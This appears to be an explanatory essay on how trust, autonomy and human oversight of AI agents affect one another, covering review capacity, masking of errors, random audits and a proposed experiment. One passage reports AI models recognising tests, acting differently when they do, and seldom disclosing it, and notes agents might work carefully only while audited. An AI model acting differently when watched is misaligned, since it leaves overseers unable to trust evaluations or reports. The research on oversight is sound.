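Passi and Singh therefore place more responsibility on the companies that build and deploy agents. They want builders to let users trace each part of a result to the steps behind it, and to highlight the information that matters for the task. They say deployers should give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, and should arrange access to its records before anything goes wrong. Without these measures, an overseer may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the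 blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The fieldwork illustrates the difficulties well, but it didn't test whether these remedies work.

### More work than people can check

Even an alert and skilled reviewer can check only a limited number of outputs. Suppose the online shop has a reviewer who can check 40 of the agent's outputs a day and finds every error in them. At first the agent produces 50 outputs a day, and 5% contain an error. A new version produces 400 a day, and 1% contain an error.

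| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs a day | 50 | 400 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Errors made a day | 2.5 | 4 |
| Outputs that nobody checks | 10 | 360 |
| Errors that escape review a day | 0.5 | 3.6 |

The agent's error rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but about seven times as many errors escape. To keep escaped errors at 0.5 a day, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.14%. The shop might still prefer the new version, since it does eight times as much work and escaped errors have fallen slightly as a share of all outputs, from 1% to 0.9%. But if each escaped error overcharges a customer, there will be about seven times as many complaints.

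The calculation assumes that the reviewer picks outputs at random. She will do better if she can tell which are risky, but to keep escaped errors at 0.5 a day, she would have to find 3.5 of the four errors while checking only a tenth of the outputs. She could also skim all 400, which would beat carefully checking a random 40 if she caught more than one error in ten.

Evidence from a real company is more reassuring, at least about visible faults. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. Monthly pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not increase. Developers also didn't seem to open more bug fixes in the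 two weeks after merging AI-written changes.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Total volume had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

Whether human oversight rose or fell as autonomy increased at this company depends on whether it is measured by the number of reviews or by the proportion of pull requests reviewed. If the changes in that proportion and in the total number of pull requests start from the same point, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the proportion reviewed fell because the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

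He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower or less visible harm. Many defects never lead to a reversal, and the number of reversals can grow even when their share of pull requests is stable, as in the shop's example. They estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. AI review may also have caught errors that people would otherwise have found. The company was an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on AI tool spending, and the study did not test whether its developers were losing the ability to review code.

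Review has also declined in some open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. The share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% for those with no sign of AI help. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", a label that suggests people who run many agents at once, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so these contributors already had less review than others before agents arrived.

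Some companies have gone further and forbidden human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The paper also reports a survey in which developers who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up with the volume of code than those who didn't. Teams with the most code to review may be the most likely to adopt AI review, so this result doesn't show that AI review is useless.

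## How checking supplies or hides the evidence for trust

A company that stops reviewing its AI agent's work misses more errors and loses its best evidence of how often the agent makes them. At the online shop, engineers might check the code agent's changes closely at first, find few errors, then trust the agent more and check less. Their trust may be well founded at that point, but with fewer checks they learn less about whether it still is. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the quality of oversight will determine how far people can trust AI systems that take on longer and more autonomous tasks.

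### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a share q of the agent's changes contain an error, and engineers check k changes at random. If they never miss an error, the probability that they find none is (1 − q)^k. When that probability is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so the engineers can rule out that value of q with 95% confidence. The highest error rate they can't rule out is

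q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

which is close to 3/k when k is large. The last column of the table shows how much weaker the evidence is if reviewers notice only a third of the errors in front of them.

| Checks without an error | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Catching a third of errors is not unusually poor. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. An engineer who approves changes without reading them will also produce a clean record, but that record is no evidence that the AI system can be trusted.

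Old checks remain good evidence as long as the agent and its tasks stay the same, so 100 clean checks from January still support the 3% bound in June. But suppliers upgrade their models, and the shop's code changes too. If the engineers have made only ten checks since the last upgrade, those checks alone leave an error rate of 26% possible, even though nobody has ever found an error.

Checking less also delays the discovery of problems. If an upgrade raised the error rate to 5%, 100 checks a month would almost certainly find an error in the first month, but ten checks would have only a 40% chance. Even at a steady error rate of 5%, cutting the checks from 100 a month to ten would reduce the errors found from about five a month to one every two months. A manager who looked only at the number of errors found could mistake this for a tenfold improvement and might cut the checks again.

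### When it is safe to stop

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, modelled how long a worker should spend checking a draft from an AI system. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error, R the time to repair it, and c the time it costs somebody later if it escapes. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and saves c − R minutes when it does. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the error rate is above

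q† = κ/(c − R)

Lijo writes that autonomy is earned by checking. If checking a task takes five minutes, repairing an error takes ten, and an error that escapes wastes ten hours, checking saves time only when the error rate is above about 0.85%. A company would need 352 checks on that kind of task, with no errors found, to be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below that threshold.

In the same example, suppose the system's error rate is well above the threshold and a worker believes it is ten times lower than it is. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but the errors they miss turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is wastes only about seven minutes. It is therefore safer to trust a new system too little than too much, unless its errors do little harm.

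Lijo also tested how beliefs about a system affect checking, using an AI model as the reviewer. The model could compare nine figures in a short financial brief with company filings, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it checked at least one figure in every brief and no errors got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. The model corrected the error whenever it checked a line that exposed one, so errors got through only when it didn't check those lines.

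A warning to treat the claimed error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment used only one model, and its instructions stated what checks and errors cost, so it is not direct evidence about people. But because Lijo changed only the stated error rate, the experiment isolates how greater trust leads to fewer checks.

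### Masking: how good reviewers hide a weak system

Checks can also hide the evidence they produce. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes by the code agent contain an error and engineers fix 90 of them before release, so that 1% of the released changes contain an error. A manager who sees only the finished code may conclude that the agent is wrong 1% of the time and remove the reviewers. Ten times as many errors will then reach customers. The 1% figure justifies trust in the agent together with its reviewers, but not in the agent alone.

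The more errors reviewers fix, the further the finished code's error rate falls below the agent's own. If they fixed only a third of the errors, the finished code would have an error rate of 6.7%, much closer to the agent's 10%. Good reviewers can also hide a decline in the agent's work. If the agent's error rate doubled to 20% and engineers still fixed nine errors in ten, the final rate would rise only from 1% to 2%.

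In Lijo's model, the finished work can contain no information about how reliable the system is. A worker with accurate beliefs about the system checks a worse one for longer, just long enough to keep the rate of escaped errors at the threshold. With the costs above, finished work would have an error rate of 0.85% whether the system was wrong 2% or 30% of the time. A manager could still tell the two systems apart by how long the checking took. The exact match depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, and the final rate varies somewhat under other assumptions.

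Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem masking and proposes a measure of it. Write σraw for the system's success rate before correction, σcorr for the success rate afterwards, and c for the share of errors that reviewers fix (not the cost of an error, as in Lijo's model). Then

σcorr = σraw + (1 − σraw)·c

and the masking index is σcorr/σraw. In Azevedo's example, the system succeeds 66.7% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, which raises the success rate to 90%. The index is 1.35, so the system looks 35% more competent than it is.

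The index understates the risk of removing reviewers from reliable systems. For the shop it is only 0.99/0.90 = 1.10, although removing the reviewers would multiply the errors by ten. Dividing the error rate without reviewers by the error rate with them would show the risk more clearly.

Masking can also mislead a company about how much review it needs. By Azevedo's formula, the share of work that people must review to reach a success rate of p is

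(p − σraw) / ((1 − σraw)·c)

To reach a target of 98%, the shop must review 89% (0.08/0.09) of the agent's changes. If the manager used the finished code's 99% instead of the agent's 90%, the formula would give a negative number, and she would conclude that no review was needed. In Azevedo's simulations, policies that relied on the success rate after corrections gave the system 36% too much authority.

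Even a system's success rate without human correction doesn't determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. It may have been easier to tell which of the second system's answers needed checking.

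### The minimum sufficient oversight principle

Azevedo's paper also proposes a general rule for allocating oversight, which is to use as little as will still meet a quality target. For each class of tasks, a company chooses a number α between 0 and 1. It minimises the total of

α² / √(σ(1 − σ))

over all classes, where σ is the uncorrected success rate, while keeping the average of α·σ at or above the target. Squaring α means that doubling the effort on one class of tasks costs four times as much. The solution makes α proportional to σ·√(σ(1 − σ)), up to a ceiling that can rise with the system's demonstrated competence.

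This quantity is highest for tasks on which the system succeeds 75% of the time. It falls to 30% of that peak for tasks with a 99% success rate, and to 42% of it for tasks with a 30% success rate. This is a sensible rule for review effort, because reviewers seldom find anything in very good work, and very bad work needs redoing. In the off-switch game, too, a check is worth most when confidence is middling.

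But Azevedo defines α as the share of work that the AI system may handle under governance. Under that definition, the rule would lead the shop to delegate less of the work its agent almost always gets right than of the work it gets wrong a quarter of the time. The formula seems to use one number for both delegation and oversight. The two therefore rise together by definition, whereas in Mohsin and colleagues' H = 1 − A, oversight falls as autonomy rises.

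The paper's treatment of old evidence is more useful. Azevedo assumes that evidence about a system loses relevance at a rate δ, while new observations arrive at a rate η. The estimate of the system's success rate then settles at

(η·s + δ·σ0) / (η + δ)

where s is its true success rate and σ0 is the estimate the company would use if it had no evidence. Suppose s = 0.8, δ = 2 and the company cautiously sets σ0 at zero. With ten observations per unit of time, the estimate is 0.67. With two, it falls to 0.40, although the system is as good as ever.

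If a company tied an agent's permissions to this estimate, it would have to reduce the agent's autonomy whenever it cut back on checking. This would break the loop in which trust leads to less checking and less checking leaves trust unchallenged. Engineers' own trust may not fade when they check less, so the company would have to write the rule into the agent's permissions.

Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations that shared its assumptions, including a fixed catch rate and agents that don't adapt to their reviewers. The simulations show that the mathematics is consistent, but they are not evidence that the rule would work in a real company.

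### Basing authority on validated evidence

An AI system's stated confidence is a tempting substitute for checks, because it costs nothing to collect. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that relies on validated evidence instead. It suits decisions, such as investments, where an organisation can blend the AI system's recommendation with one from a method it has already validated:

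decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

If the AI system recommends holding 80% of a fund in shares and the reference method recommends 40%, an α of 0.25 gives 50%. The organisation adjusts α at each decision to maximise its expected long-run gains minus penalties for risk, for intervening and for departing from the reference. It also incurs a penalty for delegating under uncertainty, which grows when its beliefs about the market are vague or changing quickly, or when it expects heavy losses.

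Dixon proved that changing only the system's stated confidence leaves the best α unchanged. A simulation gave the same result, but this adds little evidence because the quantity that the policy maximises does not include stated confidence. In a more informative simulation, the quality of the AI system's evidence improved while its stated confidence stayed roughly constant, and α rose.

Overconfidence can still affect the policy through the probabilities that the AI system gives for the possible states of the market, which the organisation uses to update its beliefs. Suppose the organisation thinks that a calm market and a crisis are equally likely. If the system gives calm a probability of 99% instead of 70%, Dixon's measure of risky uncertainty falls to about a seventh of its value, even with expected losses held constant. Delegating then looks safer, whether or not the 99% is justified.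 The policy also tracks the system's past reliability, which should eventually expose overconfidence, but only if somebody compares the system's probabilities with what happened.

That comparison is easy in finance because prices show how a recommendation would have performed even when nobody followed it. Reducing the system's authority therefore doesn't remove the evidence about it. A fault in the shop's payment code, however, may stay hidden until someone looks for it. Dixon tested the policy on simulated and historical market data, which largely avoids the feedback loop that makes trust in a code agent hard to maintain.

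In the simulations, when the AI system's quality collapsed partway through, investments under the cautious policy grew by 5.6% a year on average, while following the system completely lost 2.5% a year. When the system was consistently excellent, caution reduced the return from 8.9% to 6.1%.

Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules. The policy scored highest on his measure of good governance in three of four scenarios, and a rule that quickly falls back on the reference did best when the AI system was consistently poor. But on risk-adjusted returns, the policy tied in average rank with a rule based on stated confidence. The case for the policy therefore depends on accepting Dixon's penalties for delegating to a risky system.

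### Audits that continue when trust is high

The online shop could keep auditing a random sample of changes, however much its engineers trusted the agent. Suppose they audit 20 changes a week and catch every error in them. If the agent's error rate jumped to 5%, they would have a 64% chance of finding an error within a week and a 98% chance within four weeks. At half an hour per change, the audits would take ten hours a week. That time need not grow with the agent's output, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of changes audited rather than the share of work they cover.

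Audits help the shop decide how to treat the agent's next thousand changes, even though most would find nothing and cutting them would look like an easy saving. The value of a check in the off-switch game leaves out this benefit because it covers only the action under review. In one part of Lijo's experiment, an AI system made no errors in 140 briefs. Auditing them corrected nothing, but it put the system's error rate below about 2.1%, if each brief counts as independent evidence. A full check was worthwhile only above 4.5%, so the audits justified doing fewer checks.

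Engineers would find more errors by auditing the riskiest changes, but they also need to sample changes that nobody suspects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food-assistance programme. When the AI system flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases. The number rose to 25 when they also used ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases.

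Random audits are a poor defence against rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one change in 10,000 could take down the checkout, the shop would need to audit about 30,000 changes and find none that could. Limiting the damage the agent can do is more practical.

### Recording work before anyone corrects it

Azevedo's remedy for masking is to record the system's output before and after correction. The shop may already have most of the data, since software teams commonly store the original version of a change alongside the one they merge. The main work is deciding which edits fixed an error and which were a matter of taste.

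These records include only the errors that reviewers noticed. If the agent errs 10% of the time, the records will show an error rate of 9% when reviewers catch nine errors in ten, but 3.3% when they catch a third. To estimate the true rate, the shop has to know what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it could measure by planting errors.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used this method to test AI reviewers, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of the errors, and together they caught 93. In all seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to almost everything.

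Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so they may overstate reviewers' skill, and a small mistake about that skill greatly changes the estimate of the agent's error rate. If 1% of the finished code contains errors, the agent errs 10% of the time if reviewers catch 90% of its errors, but 20% of the time if they catch 95%. The shop would do better to have a second engineer re-examine a sample of the original changes than to infer the agent's error rate from the finished code.

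A record that a review took place is much less useful. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that it may be little evidence that an organisation could detect or stop harm. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display for reviewing an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

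### When checked work differs from unchecked work

A clean record is evidence only about work similar to what people checked. If a shop's engineers read every change an AI system makes to the payment code and none it makes to the help pages, they learn little about its work on the help pages. An AI system may also behave differently during a test, apparently because it recognises that someone is testing it.

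Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, according to Anthropic in November 2026, its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, which made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during automated behavioural audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic had barely estimated how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

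What a model writes can be a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government testing in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Some evidence also suggests that awareness makes models look safer than they are. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

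Random audits of real work avoid part of this problem. If the shop picks which changes to audit only after the agent has finished them, the agent cannot know which ones to do more carefully. It might still do all of them more carefully because any could be audited. The audits would then give an accurate error rate while they continued, but the shop could not assume the rate would stay the same once the agent had reason to believe they had stopped.

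## How to test whether the three depend on one another

If engineers who trust the code agent more also check it less, their trust may be the reason. But a better version of the agent may have both raised their trust and left them fewer errors to find, or a busy month may have reduced checking while trust rose for an unrelated reason. To choose between such explanations, researchers have to change trust, autonomy and oversight one at a time and see whether the other two change as well.

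### Four rival hypotheses

Trust and oversight may be substitutes. If so, engineers who came to trust the agent more would check it less, and engineers who got better ways to check it would need to trust it less. At any given level of autonomy, trust and checking should then move in opposite directions.

If trust and checking are complements, each increases the other. Engineers who check sound work come to trust the system more, and become willing to hand over work they would otherwise have done themselves, which gives them more to check. Trust and checking should then rise and fall together, probably along with autonomy.

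Influence might also run one way, from trust to autonomy and oversight. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) takes this view of delegation, in which trust matters because it affects whether users accept an AI system's recommendations. If this hypothesis is right, a company could change the agent's permissions or the cost of auditing it without affecting how much the company's engineers trust the agent.

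Trust, autonomy and oversight may also have no effect on one another and instead share a common cause, such as the agent's reliability or the stakes. In the model by Huang and colleagues, for example, the same costs, stakes, reliability and skill determine both delegation and checking. Delegation and checking would change together whenever the system improved, but if an employer forced a change in one, the other might not change.

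Management researchers have tested the first two hypotheses on companies that work together, with conflicting results. In a sample of information service exchanges, *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?* found that managers combined more customised contracts with closer relationships, which supports the view that the two are complements. Rai, Keil and colleagues (2012), in *Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process Outsourcing*, studied 335 outsourcing ventures and found that elements of contracts and relationships acted as substitutes in satisfying clients. Both findings can be true, because managers may adopt two practices together even if having one makes the other less useful, much as a cautious driver may buy both better brakes and more insurance. The four hypotheses here concern whether trust changes how much people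 check, not whether checking is less useful to people who trust.

The answer may also change over time. *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations* (Lumineau, Long and colleagues, 2023) cites research on business alliances in which the same arrangements acted as complements at one stage and substitutes at another. It also discusses the influential idea that control and trust form a "duality", in which each continually defines and creates the other. Nobody has made that idea measurable, so no result could count against it yet.

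### What to measure

The most widely used questionnaire about trust in machines is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", and respondents rate each from 1 to 7. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scale works for AI. In one study, 270 people each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that had performed either well or badly. Average trust in the medical app was 4.66 when it had performed well and 2.66 when it had performed badly, and the other two systems showed similar differences. Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system.

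Some of the 12 statements would be poor measures of trust in a study of delegation. "The system is reliable" is about perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. People should rate "I am familiar with the system" higher as they use an agent more, so greater autonomy could raise the score without raising trust. Researchers could analyse such items separately.

Distrust may also need its own score. McGrath and colleagues found that most of the statements about deception and harm grouped separately from the positive ones. The National Academies review suggests that actively suspecting a teammate may be a different state of mind from looking for reasons to trust it. An engineer might be very confident in the code agent's skill and still worry that someone has hacked it, and a single average would hide both attitudes.

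Twelve questions are too many to ask every few minutes, and the interruptions could affect how people work with the system. McGrath and colleagues therefore developed a three-question version for repeated use.

Researchers have to distinguish the autonomy an agent is permitted from the autonomy it exercises. If the code agent may merge every change but asks about half of them, it exercises less autonomy than it is permitted. A new version that asked more often would exercise even less, although its permissions had not changed. Permitted autonomy is the better measure of the principal's decision, while exercised autonomy better reflects how much work the agent does alone.

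Permissions can also be a poor guide to what an agent ends up doing. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, another decided only on actions that an AI model referred to them, and the third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so the assistant had little permission to act alone. Yet 148 of the 245 unrequested actions in this group went ahead, 133 of them because a participant approved them.

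Measures of oversight should separate the amount of checking from the errors people catch. *Looks Fine to Me* makes this distinction and adds perceived oversight, people's own view of how well they checked. Each participant supervised a coding agent on six programming tasks, two of which contained a fault that the automatic tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Typing and cursor movement were much less informative. Participants spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks could overlook its most careful reviewers. Time is a better measure of effort, but the company would still need to plant errors to find out whether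 that effort achieved anything.

### When the measure of trust supplies the answer

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, list nine kinds of behaviour that researchers have used to measure trust. Among these, delegating a task counts as a sign of trust, while verifying a system's work or intervening in it counts as a sign of distrust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* identifies the principle behind such measures, that people who trust a system oversee it less and delegate more to it. The principle may well be true, but researchers who build it into their measure of trust can't then test it.

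A trust measure based partly on behaviour can correlate strongly with checking even when trust and checking are unrelated. Suppose engineers' answers to a trust questionnaire have no relation to how much they check. A researcher puts both on the same scale and averages the questionnaire score with the amount of work each engineer leaves unchecked. The combined score will have a correlation of −0.71 with checking, because checking makes up half of it. If behaviour makes up only a quarter of the score, the correlation is still −0.32, which many researchers would publish as evidence that trust reduces oversight.

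Measures of delegation can have the same problem. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* treats a person as delegating when they leave an AI system's output unrevised. That suits a study of whether people accept advice, but in a study of oversight it would group an engineer who read a change closely and found nothing wrong with one who never opened it.

Kohn and colleagues acknowledge that these behaviours are not strictly measures of trust. Workload also affects them, and people with too little to do may verify a system's work to pass the time.

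Kohn and colleagues recommend combining behavioural measures with questionnaires. To test whether trust, autonomy and oversight affect one another, researchers should also avoid counting the same event towards two of them. They should measure trust with the questionnaire, autonomy from the permission settings, and oversight from records of what people inspected and which errors they caught. The questionnaire should not ask "Would you let this agent work unchecked?", because the answer would mix oversight into the trust score.

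### Why correlations cannot settle the matter

Good measures don't solve the problem that each variable may affect the others. Let T be an engineer's trust and C the amount of checking, and suppose that they settle at levels where

C = u − b·T

T = v + c·C

Here b is how much trust reduces checking, and c is how much checking raises trust by showing that the agent's work is sound. Everything else that affects checking, such as deadlines, is in u, and everything else that affects trust, such as temperament, is in v. If u and v are unrelated, the correlation between trust and checking has the same sign as

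c·Var(u) − b·Var(v)

where Var means variance, a measure of how much something differs from one engineer to another.

Suppose b and c are both 0.5, so that trust and checking each have a substantial effect on the other. If u and v vary equally, the correlation is zero, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that trust and checking are unrelated. If deadlines differ so much that u has four times the variance of v, the correlation is positive and the two look like complements. If v has four times the variance of u, the correlation is negative and they look like substitutes. Yet b and c are the same in all three cases. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the misleading correlation more precise.

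Researchers can solve the problem by changing either v or u for a randomly chosen group without changing the other. Showing these engineers a better record of the agent's work changes v but not u. Raising v by 1 raises trust by 0.8 and lowers checking by 0.4. Dividing the change in checking by the change in trust gives −0.5, which is −b. Making checks easier for a random group raises u instead, and comparing the changes gives c. Economists call this kind of randomised change an instrument.

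Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, analysed a similar problem in companies that choose several practices at once. A company with excellent reviewers might gain more than others from both delegating and auditing, and therefore do a lot of both. If researchers can't observe the reviewers' quality, the two practices will look like complements even if neither makes the other more worthwhile. Athey and Stern also showed that several common methods can all be biased in the same direction, so agreement between them doesn't show that the result is right. Their solution requires outside variables that influence the practices but are unrelated to the hidden benefits.

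Researchers can adjust for the common causes they have measured, but there are many possible ones. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* lists a system's performance, workload, the environment and risk as major influences on whether people use automation. The same problem affects findings from usage data, such as the one repeated in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that experienced users both auto-approve and interrupt agents more often.

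### A separate lever for each variable

A displayed record of the agent's past work can change trust, as the medical app's history did for McGrath and colleagues' participants. But the record may also affect checking directly. Someone who reads that the agent was right 19 times out of 20 knows that a check will probably find nothing, and might skip it without having any particular attitude to the agent. A published record could also suggest that somebody else is already checking. Researchers could detect these direct effects by asking participants how often they think the agent is wrong, paying them for accurate estimates, and asking who they believe has reviewed its work.

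Researchers can vary autonomy by imposing a permission setting. Participants may take a permissive setting as a sign that the agent is good and trust it more, so the researchers should tell them that a computer assigned the setting at random. They also have to measure oversight the same way under every setting. If one group must approve each action and the other need not, counting approvals as checks would make autonomy reduce oversight by definition. A better measure is whether participants open the details of an action, provided both groups can choose whether to do so.

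Yan's experiment shows how a permission setting can distort later comparisons. Participants who wrote rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, against 40% for participants who decided on every action. But "never" rules had already blocked 31 of the rule-writing group's 245 unrequested actions, and "allow" rules had let 15 through, so participants with stricter rules made fewer of the later decisions. Across all 245 actions, 60% went ahead, which reduces the gap between the groups from more than 26 percentage points to 20. Yan treats the larger gap as an association among the actions that people saw, not as an effect of the permission system. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group alone, so not everyone was randomly assigned.

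For oversight, researchers can vary how easy it is to check the agent's work. Adding a delay before the details open is better than changing how informative the display is, because extra information could also change trust. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, showing people the steps an agent had taken gave them useful context but could also justify relying on it too much. Kohn and colleagues mention an experiment in which each verification took 30 seconds of participants' time. People may blame the agent for a long wait and trust it less, so researchers could tell them that the company's records system causes the delay. They could then check whether trust differs between the groups before anyone opens the details.

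If easier checks change trust because people discover what the agent's work is like, that change is the effect of oversight on trust that the experiment is meant to measure, not a confound.

### An experiment with all three levers

The experiment needs hundreds of people, so it should use a job that doesn't require programmers. Participants could oversee an agent that works out refunds for the online shop's customers. In each of 20 rounds, the agent proposes a refund. The participant can accept it, or open the order, compare the figures and correct any mistake. Participants earn money for each correct refund and lose a larger sum for each wrong one. They learn their results only at the end, so until then checking is the only way to find out how well the agent is doing.

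| Variable | What the researchers change | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The record that participants see at the start | The agent got 16 of 20 past refunds right | The agent got 19 of 20 right |
| Autonomy | The permission they impose | The agent pays only if the participant approves | The agent pays unless the participant stops it |
| Oversight | The wait before an order opens | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |

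Combining the settings gives eight groups, and a computer assigns participants to them at random. Everyone supervises the same agent on the same refunds. An agent that is wrong 15% of the time will fairly often produce batches of 20 with 19 correct and batches with 16 correct, so both records can be genuine. The researchers should tell participants afterwards that they selected the records.

The first ten rounds contain no errors, and the researchers plant three errors among the last ten, because checking can raise or lower trust depending on what it reveals. If errors appeared from the start, participants who can check easily would find more of them and might trust the agent less, even if checking sound work raises trust. Giving the three-item trust scale before the first round and after the tenth and twentieth would separate the effect of checking sound work from the effect of finding errors.

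After round 20, participants choose the agent's permissions for ten more rounds, again with money at stake. This stage is needed to test whether trust or oversight affects autonomy, because the researchers set autonomy themselves in the earlier rounds. Some participants will probably keep their earlier setting out of habit, which the researchers could reduce by requiring everyone to make a fresh choice.

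Every group should face the same planted errors, because some are much harder to fix than others. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants' success at fixing hidden faults ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Finding one error can also affect how people handle the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people become more alert after a failure and soon relax. Randomising the errors' positions would keep this effect from favouring one group.

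### How many people it would take

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of people who check a given refund. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

where p1 and p2 are the two shares. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p1 = 0.3 and p2 = 0.4, n is about 350, so the experiment needs about 700 people. The same 700 can serve all three levers, because half of them see the better record, half have the more autonomous agent and half get the cheaper checks.

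Detecting an interaction takes far more people than detecting a single lever's effect of the same size. For example, the researchers might ask whether a better record reduces checking more when checks are expensive. They would have to estimate the record's effect separately at each cost, using half the people for each estimate, and then subtract one estimate from the other. The difference has four times the variance of the estimate of a single lever's effect. Detecting an interaction of ten percentage points therefore takes about 2,800 people in total, and detecting one of five points takes about 11,200.

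Interactions may matter a great deal. If people switch abruptly between ways of working, as in Huang and colleagues' model, easier checks might have no effect on most of them and a large effect on those close to a switch, so the average effect could be misleading. Yan's groups had 34 to 44 people each, and the confidence interval for the difference between writing rules and approving everything ran from 8 to 32 percentage points. A study with groups of that size can detect large effects of a whole permission system, but not a moderate interaction between two of its features.

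Repeated rounds reduce the numbers, though by less than one might hope, because someone who checks in one round is likely to check in the next. If ρ is the correlation between a person's decisions in different rounds, observing k rounds multiplies the required number of people by

(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With 20 rounds and ρ = 0.3, the multiplier is about 0.34, so 120 people per group would be enough to detect the change in checking. Adding more rounds would not bring the multiplier below 0.3. However, each person sees only three planted errors, so detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of errors caught would take about 190 people per group at the same correlation. More planted errors would lower that number, but would also make the agent seem worse and reduce trust. The value of ρ is a guess, and a pilot study would have to estimate it.

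### Which results would refute each hypothesis

The predictions about trust in the table apply to the first ten rounds, when everything the participants can find is sound.

| Hypothesis | Results that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Trust and oversight are substitutes | The better record raises trust but doesn't reduce checking, or cheaper checks lead to more checking and raise trust |
| They are complements | The better record raises trust and reduces checking, or extra checking of sound work fails to raise trust |
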